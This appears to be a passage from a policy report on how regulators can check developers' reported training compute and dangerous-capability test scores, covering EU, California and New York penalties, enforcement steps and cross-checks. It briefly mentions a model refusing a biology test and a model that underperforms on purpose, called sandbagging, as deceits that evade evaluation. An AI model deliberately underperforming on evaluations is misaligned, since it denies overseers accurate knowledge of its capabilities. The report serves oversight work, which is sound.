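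The largest gap is elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a biology test because it refused to answer, and an enclave would have validly signed that score. A regulator can narrow the gap by bringing its own test harness into the enclave and insisting on a version of the model with safeguards off, but somebody still has to write a good harness.

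## Penalties for misreporting

No check described so far would catch every false figure, so regulators also rely on penalties to deter developers from submitting one. A large company that misleads the European Commission risks a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which could be less than a popular model earns in a day.

### What each law punishes

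*Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

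To impose a penalty, the Commission must find that the developer acted "intentionally or negligently", so carelessness is enough. The offences include breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and refusing access to a model for an evaluation.

Developers must send a notification when they cross the threshold, and a false compute figure in it would probably break the Act's rules. A false answer to a formal request for information is itself an offence. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, every request must state the fines for a bad answer, and a developer that replies through its lawyers remains responsible for what the lawyers supply.

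It is less clear whether penalties apply to a false answer given in an informal conversation. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) expects the AI Office to continue, and perhaps intensify, its informal compliance dialogues with developers. If an answer matters, the office should repeat the question in a formal request.

California's SB 53 bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. An analysis by the California Legislature puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to the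 California State Assembly.

New York's RAISE Act contains nearly the same ban. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the Act, sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Lawmakers cut these sums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can owe a penalty under it yet.

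| Law | Main reporting offences | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Wrong, incomplete or misleading information; refused access; breaking the rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Missing documents; false statements about catastrophic risk or the safety framework; breaking the framework | $1 million per violation |
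| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

Neither state requires developers to publish a compute figure. Both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the reports they require cover matters such as the release date, intended uses and, for the largest developers, the results of risk assessments. A developer that wrongly decided it was below the threshold would therefore break the law mainly by not publishing those reports. To win a case, the state's attorney general would first have to prove the compute total.

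California may make this easier. Its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and consider whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered.

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every developer above the compute threshold, but the penalties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. A developer with less revenue that lied about a dangerous test result would break either state's law but face no civil penalty under it.

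In New York, large developers must also file a disclosure statement that lists their owners, contacts and any other information the state's new AI office requires. The office could presumably require them to include training compute. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to correct false information in its statement, which comes to only $365,000 a year.

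### An EU case from first request to fine

Suppose a developer tells the Commission that its model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the EU threshold of 10^25, but a cloud firm's records suggest a higher total. The Commission could start with a structured dialogue or formally request the job logs and utilisation records straight away. If the answer is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model using the access powers it gained in August 2026.

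*Article 93* also allows the European Commission to request changes before imposing any fine. The Commission can ask the developer to bring its documentation into line with the Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, it can ask for measures to reduce that risk. A developer of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments during a dialogue with the Commission, which can make them binding and take no further action.

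The European Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. Its procedural regulation allows these measures only if there is an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A concealed evaluation result showing that a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers might meet that test, but an understated compute figure rarely would by itself.

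To impose a fine, the Commission would then go through these steps:

1. It opens proceedings. It can use its investigative powers before this point, so it may already have most of its evidence.
2. It sends the developer its preliminary findings, along with the documents they mention, after removing business secrets. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file without redactions, but its employees cannot.
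3. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can run to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence such as job logs. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.
4. The Commission fines the developer or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.
5. The developer can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

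The size of the penalty depends on the nature, seriousness and duration of the offence. The Commission must also take account of any commitments the developer has made, including those under a code of practice.

The Commission has five years from the day of the offence to impose a fine. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts this period, up to a total of ten years. If a developer gave a false answer on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until 1 March 2032 to fine it. A further request on 1 March 2031 would extend the deadline to 1 March 2036, and later requests could not extend it past 1 March 2037. Time spent in court does not count. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Each step it takes to enforce payment restarts that period, and the period pauses while the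 developer has extra time to pay or a court has suspended enforcement.

The five-year limitation period for a continuing offence starts only when the offence stops. A failure to notify the Commission about a model probably continues until the developer sends the notification, while a false answer may count as a single act on the day the developer gave it. The Commission therefore has more time to pursue a suspected undeclared training run than a suspected false answer, provided the records still exist. Developers should have to keep job logs and test transcripts for at least as long as the Commission can bring a case.

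### Proving that a compute figure is false

The developer in the example could defend its figure of 8 × 10^24 by pointing to the 30% margin that the Commission allows for "best judgement" estimates. If the records showed a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, a fine would be hard to justify unless the developer had known that total.

Suppose instead that the cloud firm's invoices show 9.1 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation that gives about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 62% above the reported 8 × 10^24 and well outside the margin. But the invoices do not record utilisation, and the reported figure would be correct if the developer had achieved only 25%, which is low but within the usual range of 20 to 60%.

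The Commission would therefore need the utilisation logs, or the chips' operation counts if the cloud firm had kept them. If these showed 40% utilisation, the reported figure would be wrong. The Commission would then have to show that the developer was at least careless. A budget from before the run that assumed 40% would be good evidence, because the developer would have used the higher figure when its own money was at stake.

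The fault requirement in Article 101 is met if a careful developer would have noticed the mistake. This helps the Commission when, for example, an engineer combines a utilisation percentage with the wrong peak speed, because an investigator may never learn whether the engineer did so on purpose. However, in EU competition cases, which follow a similar procedure, the courts give the company the benefit of any doubt, and they may well do the same here.

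### Proving that a true score is misleading

A developer can mislead a regulator about a test without reporting a wrong number. Suppose its safety framework requires expensive security measures if a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer reports a score of 12% but does not mention that it ran the test with safeguards on and a small token budget. In another run of the same tasks, recorded in the developer's logs, a copy of the model saved a week earlier solved 35% with safeguards off and ten times as many tokens.

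A re-test with the published set-up would give about 12% and appear to support the developer. To show that the report was misleading, a regulator would have to argue that the other run was the relevant one. The developer could reply that customers never use the model without safeguards, that the larger budget was unrealistic, or that the earlier copy was a different model. Some of these replies might be reasonable, and the developer could make any of them without disputing the measurements.

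In the EU, much depends on how the Commission words its request. If it asks for "the model's score on the hacking test", the developer can answer 12% and argue later about what the phrase meant. If it asks for every run of the test on any saved copy of the model, with the settings for each, an answer that omits a run that scored 35% is incomplete. It is much easier to prove that a developer left out a run than that its choice of run was misleading.

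An attorney general in California or New York would have a harder case, because the statement has to be materially misleading and both states' laws exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer's sincere belief is therefore not a defence if no sensible tester would share it. In a civil case, the attorney general would normally have to show only that the allegation was more likely true than not.

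It may be easier to penalise the developer for failing to follow its own framework, which both states can do if the developer is large. If the company had promised in its framework to measure a model's full ability with safeguards off, basing its decision on the 12% would break that promise. But developers write these frameworks themselves, so such penalties give them a reason to make vaguer promises.

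The timing of the evidence also matters. If an outside tester gets 35% months after release by using a better harness, the developer may still have honestly reported what it knew when it published 12%. The case for a penalty would be much stronger if the developer already had the higher score in its logs when it published the lower one. Both states let developers redact trade secrets and security details from published documents but require them to keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator would have records to start from.

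### The Workado case

Consumer-protection law already applies to companies that exaggerate how well their AI works. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a proposed settlement with Workado, a company that had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%, about what guessing would achieve on an equal mix of human and AI writing.

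The two figures may not have come from the same kind of test. The FTC alleged that Workado told customers its tool was built using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model had been trained to work well only on academic writing. A high score on academic text would not have supported a claim about all text. The same problem arises when a developer reports a hacking score from one set-up as though it applied to every set-up.

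The FTC made the order final in August 2025. It prohibits Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The order also requires Workado to keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports.

AI regulators could copy the evidence requirement. A developer that reported a low hacking score would have to keep records showing that it had seriously tried to get a higher one. The regulator could then act on missing records without first establishing what the model can really do.

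The Workado case is a weaker precedent for small discrepancies. Workado's advertised figure was 45 points above the independent result, while Epoch AI's re-tests of leading models on GPQA Diamond mostly came within three points of the published scores. The case also concerned a company that overstated its product's quality to customers. Understating a model's dangerous abilities to a regulator is a different kind of deception and may not cost customers any money.

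### Whether the fines are large enough

A developer that cared only about money would misreport if the gain was larger than the expected fine:

G > p · F

A developer that misreports breaks even when p = G ÷ F, where p is the chance that a regulator discovers and punishes the misreporting, G is the developer's gain from misreporting, and F is the fine.

A large developer with a turnover of €20 billion would gain €30 million by avoiding a three-week delay to a model that brings in €10 million a week. A smaller developer with a turnover of €200 million might save €3 million by avoiding the duties that apply above the threshold. The figures in the table assume that a euro equals a dollar and that the developer has committed a single first violation.

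| Developer | Law | Maximum fine | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, gains €30 million | EU | €600 million | 5% |
| Large, gains €30 million | California or New York | $1 million | Even certain punishment would not be enough |
| Smaller, gains €3 million | EU | €15 million | 20% |
| Smaller, gains €3 million | California or New York | None | No penalty to deter it |

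The state penalties could add up if a court counted each false statement or missing document separately. The large developer would have to commit 31 violations in California, or 11 in New York, before the maximum penalties exceeded its gain. New York's original maximum penalty for a repeat violation, $30 million, would have cancelled out the gain by itself.

The EU result assumes the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed a tenth of that, deterring the large developer would require a 50% chance of punishment instead of 5%. Punishment also depends on several steps, each of which may fail. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody notices a false compute figure, a 50% chance that the Commission can then prove it is false, and a 50% chance that it then pursues the case to a fine. The overall chance of punishment is 7.5%, just above the 5% needed to deter the large developer at the maximum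 fine.

The chance of proving that a test score is misleading might be only 20%. The overall chance of a fine would then be 3%, and the expected fine would be smaller than the gain from misreporting. These percentages are invented, but a fine that deters false compute figures could easily fail to deter misleading scores, because it is harder to prove that a score is misleading.

Nobody can yet estimate the chance of a fine from past cases. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, and developers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. A case would have had to go from first request to final decision in about four months to produce a fine by December 2026.

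Misreporting can have consequences besides fines. If the Commission made the large developer withdraw its model from the EU for a year, and the EU supplied a fifth of the model's revenue, the company would lose about €100 million in revenue. Customers and investors might also stop trusting its other figures. Such consequences could matter more than the fine in California, where the fine is small but a public finding of dishonesty would be embarrassing.

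### How misreporting comes to light

Employees are the most likely source for a test result that a developer has left out, because often nobody outside the company knows it exists. People with a professional connection to a developer can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to anonymously send reports to the AI Office, attach documents and answer follow-up questions. The office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

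The EU set up its whistleblower tool for the AI Act before its rules against retaliation covered reports about breaches of the Act. That coverage began on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute considers it unclear whether the rules cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. It is also doubtful how much they would help an engineer in San Francisco whose employer and contract are both American.

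California protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That description fits someone who runs hacking tests, but it may not fit an engineer who manages the cluster and knows how many chip-hours a run took. Lawmakers also dropped contractors from the protection before passing the bill. New York's final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and it also omits an earlier requirement for outside audits.

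Companies that build products on a developer's model can also complain to the European Commission. They are well placed to notice if the model performs much worse than its documentation claims, but they rarely know anything about its training compute. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which include the rules on documentation and evaluations. A company could use it to challenge the compute figure in a model's documentation, but not to report a developer's failure to notify the Commission about a model above the compute threshold, because that duty is in Article 52.

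These complaints are confidential but not anonymous, and the complainant must explain the alleged breach in enough detail for the Commission to assess it. A small company that depends on one developer's model may not want to risk complaining. If its complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear its views before closing the case without a fine.

An outside auditor could find a false compute figure or a false evaluation result, but its contract may let the developer control what the auditor publishes. Regulators should insist that no contract can stop an auditor from reporting a suspected false figure directly to them.

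## Using compute and test results to check each other

Models trained with more compute usually score higher on tests, so a regulator can check whether a developer's reported compute and test scores are consistent. If a model scores far above others with the same declared compute, its developer may have used more than it declared. The developer may not have tested a model properly if it scores poorly on a dangerous task despite an enormous amount of training compute.

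### Inferring compute from scores

Scaling laws link training compute to a model's loss, the size of its prediction errors. Loss in turn predicts benchmark scores, though less reliably. Erben and colleagues suggest working backwards from a model's scores to the pre-training compute that would normally produce them. They would use this estimate to spot-check models that developers declare to be clearly below the threshold and, in theory, to find undeclared runs. The regulator needs no confidential information from the developer, because any customer can obtain the scores.

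A single benchmark is not enough to check reported training compute. Erben and colleagues cite a study in which researchers raised a small model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, from 45% to 68% with only about 2% more compute. Averages over many tasks follow compute more closely. Epoch AI's index pools 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, but it would need adapting to check training compute. Fourteen of the benchmarks use scores that developers reported themselves. The index also takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, which makes sense for measuring ability but mixes in compute used after training.

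A regulator could instead run its own comparison:

1. Choose models that have well-documented training compute and came out at about the same time as the suspect model.
2. Run the same benchmarks on all of them, with one harness and a small, fixed token budget.
3. Fit a line through the results for the documented models.
4. Find the compute at which the line reaches the suspect model's score.

The line has the form

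S = a + b·log₁₀(C)

where S is the average score, C is training compute, a sets the height of the line, and b is the number of points a model gains from ten times as much compute. Solving for compute gives

C = 10^((S − a) ÷ b)

Suppose, using invented figures, that b is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and that models typically score 5 points above or below the line. Five points is half of a tenfold step on a log scale, so the compute estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of about three. The 95% range would run from about a tenth of the estimate to ten times it.

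With that much scatter, the method could catch only very large lies. If a developer trained a typical model with 10^25 FLOP and declared 3 × 10^23, the model would score 15 points above the line, three times the usual scatter. If the developer declared 6 × 10^24, the model would score about 2 points above the line, which is within the usual scatter.

Still, document checks are worst at catching very large lies. A developer that falsifies both its chip time and its token count can make a run of any size look small on paper, but it can't easily make the model look weak, because it would have to suppress the scores it uses to sell the model.

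### Innocent reasons for a high score

Better algorithms can produce the same result with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with about a sixth of its compute, so a regulator that compared new models with two-year-old ones would suspect almost every developer of underreporting compute. Comparing models of the same age corrects for average progress, but not for a developer whose algorithms are better than its rivals'.

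Distillation has a similar effect, and Ansari mentions it as a way to reach comparable capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. Because the Commission's rules exempt the teacher model's training, a surprisingly high score and a low compute figure may both be correct. The regulator should then ask which teacher the developer used and how much compute went into generating private training data.

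A model can also do better by using more compute when it answers, for example by reasoning at length or choosing the best of several attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a compute threshold as powerful as those above it. However, a model as capable as GPT-4 might waste most of the extra compute if given 100,000 times the usual amount. A fixed token budget removes much of this effect from the comparison, but not the benefit of training the model to reason well.

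OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example of how the inference can fail. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks such as coding. Ranking the two models' compute by their coding scores would probably have put them in the wrong order.

Epoch attributes the result to post-training. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's example, a developer could cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate based on limited data,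 and the reduction varies by benchmark.

In the hypothetical example, an error of that size would be at the edge of the 95% range. A high score is therefore a reason to question the developer, but is never enough by itself for a penalty. The innocent explanations leave records. A developer that distilled its model can name the teacher model, and one that relied on reinforcement learning will have logs of that training.

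### When the score is low for the compute

A developer might declare 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute but report a hacking score typical of models trained with a tenth of that. The cause may be weak elicitation or sandbagging, or the model may be less capable than expected for its compute. Epoch notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies.

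The model's other scores can help distinguish between these explanations. A model that turned out worse than expected for its compute should do badly at most tasks, including ordinary programming. If the model programs as well as its compute would suggest and fails only at hacking, the developer should explain the difference. There may be a good reason, such as the removal of hacking material from the training data, but the regulator should see the elicitation log before accepting it.

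### The argument for compute as a first filter

Since compute is such an imperfect guide to what a model can do, it may seem odd to build a law on it. Heim and Koessler defend the practice by limiting what compute has to decide. Their argument has five premises:

1. Regulators cannot examine every model closely, so they need a cheap way to choose.
2. Compute is related to risk closely enough to make that choice.
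3. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can verify it without seeing the model.
4. Evaluations are a better guide to risk, but they cost more and come later.
5. A crude measure should trigger only cheap or reversible duties, while a precise one can justify expensive and lasting ones.

If all five hold, compute should determine which models get attention, and evaluations should then determine which safeguards they need. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform's size is a weak indicator of how harmful it is.

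The first and fourth premises are hard to dispute. The first also implies that the filter must exclude most models, which a fixed threshold will do less and less as more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

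The third premise holds when a separate cloud firm has the records, but is much weaker when the developer owns the data centre. Even then, a regulator can usually estimate an upper bound on the compute used, which it cannot do for a dangerous capability.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for duties such as registration, where a company caught by mistake only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. The EU also requires measures such as risk mitigation and cybersecurity. Heim and Koessler accept some precautions at this stage, provided the developer can drop them if evaluations later show they are unnecessary.

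### Hooker's objection

The second premise is the most controversial. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. If this is right, a compute figure that a regulator has fully verified could still be a poor measure of risk.

She points out that two models can have identical compute figures even if only one of them had safety training. She also criticises the separate threshold of 10^23 operations that the 2023 US executive order set for models trained mainly on biological data. One such model used about six times that much compute but did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid this lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total.

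Some of her other evidence concerns model size rather than compute. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But a model with a tenth of the parameters takes as much compute to train if it trains on ten times as many tokens. Comparisons like this are better evidence against a threshold based on parameters than against one based on FLOP.

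Hooker recommends a threshold that moves each year with the models developers release, and an index that combines compute with other measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on her essay, also suggests moving thresholds and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Hooker led Cohere's research lab at the time, and Cohere develops models that such rules could affect. An index might follow risk more closely, but if it included test scores, regulators would have to deal with undisclosed runs and weak elicitation before they knew which models to examine.

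In reply to Hooker, Erben and colleagues agree that smaller models will come to do what once took much more compute. They don't think this requires a lower threshold, because the EU can also classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact. The threshold can then target the largest models, and the Commission can deal with a dangerous smaller one individually.

That answers the objection that a compute threshold will miss some dangerous models, but the Commission still has the harder job of finding them. A developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the Commission would have to learn about the danger from public tests, complaints or its scientific panel. It would then depend on evaluation results, which are harder to verify than training compute.

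Their answer about the compute a model uses when answering is less convincing. They exclude it from a threshold for developers because they expect other companies to apply the techniques that use it after release. But developers themselves now sell models with adjustable reasoning effort, and changing that setting alone moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by tens of points.

Erben and colleagues also note that compute thresholds would stop working entirely if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving existing ones through post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but GPT-5 was a step in that direction. Epoch expects that step to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small part of total training compute for much more than another year. Compute can still separate the leading models from the thousands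 of small ones, which is all a first filter has to do, but it is a poor way to rank the leading models.

### A case near the threshold

Suppose a developer tells the Commission that its model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and solved only 4 of 50 hacking tasks. With the Commission's 30% margin, the true compute could be as high as 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold of 10^25. But records from the developer's cloud provider show that it rented 7 million H100-hours, enough for about 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

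The two figures differ by a factor of 1.7. Honest estimates by different methods can differ by a factor of two, so the gap isn't evidence of dishonesty. If the Commission took the geometric mean, as Erben and colleagues propose, it would get 7.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Inferring compute from test scores wouldn't resolve the difference, because such estimates vary by more than a factor of 1.7.

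Suppose also that the developer's figure comes from 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. At 40% utilisation, that training would need only 4.2 million chip-hours, which leaves 2.8 million unaccounted for. The table lists four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What the logs would show | Compute that counts |
|---|---|---|
| The training was inefficient | 10 trillion tokens over all 7 million hours, at 24% utilisation | 6 × 10^24 |
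| The developer left out tokens | 16.6 trillion tokens at 40% utilisation | About 10^25 |
| The developer generated private training data | 2.8 million hours spent producing text that it used in training | Up to about 10^25 |
| An experiment failed | 2.8 million hours on a job whose results the developer discarded | 6 × 10^24, unless the final model reused its parameters |

The Commission should first send a formal request for information, asking for the utilisation logs, the token count for each phase and a list of every large job that used the rented chips, including what each job produced. The request should also cover every run of the hacking test, with its settings, so that the developer has to answer before it knows the results of the Commission's own tests.

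It makes sense to start with the information request because it needs no access to the model and could distinguish between the four explanations within weeks. The law also normally requires the AI Office to request information about a model declared below the threshold before evaluating it.

While it waits, the Commission can test the public version of the model as any customer could. Ordinary benchmarks won't settle a gap of 1.7, but they could reveal a much larger one. If the model performed like others trained with 10^26 FLOP, the Commission should also ask about distillation and chips rented from other providers. Strong programming scores would cast doubt on the hacking result.

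What happens next depends on the developer's answer:

- If the logs show more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high impact capabilities, and the developer must notify the Commission. It may then use its low hacking score to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission should re-test the model with its safeguards off before accepting that argument.
- If the answer is incomplete, the AI Office can open an evaluation and demand the logs and a safeguards-off model itself.
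- If the logs leave the total too close to call, more work on compute may be wasted. At 40% utilisation the 7 million hours come to just under 10^25 FLOP, and at 41% they come to just over. The Commission should turn to the model's capabilities, which can justify designation whatever the compute figure is.
- If the logs confirm 6 × 10^24 and the public tests raise no concerns, the Commission should close the file.

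Designation comes last because it needs evidence about what the model can do, and most of that evidence comes from the earlier steps. The order should change if there is already good evidence of danger. For example, if outside researchers had used the public model to solve 30 of the 50 hacking tasks, the Commission could start with designation. That would give it a second legal ground for an evaluation, so it would not have to wait for the argument about utilisation to end.

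The last outcome leaves a gap, because a developer that answers every question about a model below the threshold may never have to provide a version with its safeguards off. The model's low hacking score could then stand without a proper re-test. The Commission could ask for access anyway, but the developer could refuse.

### The two numbers side by side

The detection limits below apply to a single declared model. No survey has counted honest mistakes, so the row for them is a judgement based on the rules and on published re-tests.

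| | Training compute | Evaluation results |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | The developer, and often a cloud firm, chip seller or utility | The developer, though anyone with access to the model can produce new evidence |
| Access needed | Invoices, job logs and token counts, but not the model | A public interface for an ordinary benchmark; a safeguards-off model and internal records for a dangerous capability |
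| Smallest error a check would usually detect | About a factor of two from documents and invoices; anything beyond the 30% margin with trustworthy utilisation logs | About 7 points from one run of a 198-question test, or 2 points from 16 runs; no fixed figure for a dangerous capability |
| Probable commonest honest error | Leaving out compute that the rules count, or combining utilisation with the wrong peak speed | Using a different prompt, harness or token budget |
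| Hardest deceit to find | Attributing part of the training to a failed experiment, or hiding a run in the developer's own data centre | Leaving out a damaging run, or testing a model that underperforms on purpose |
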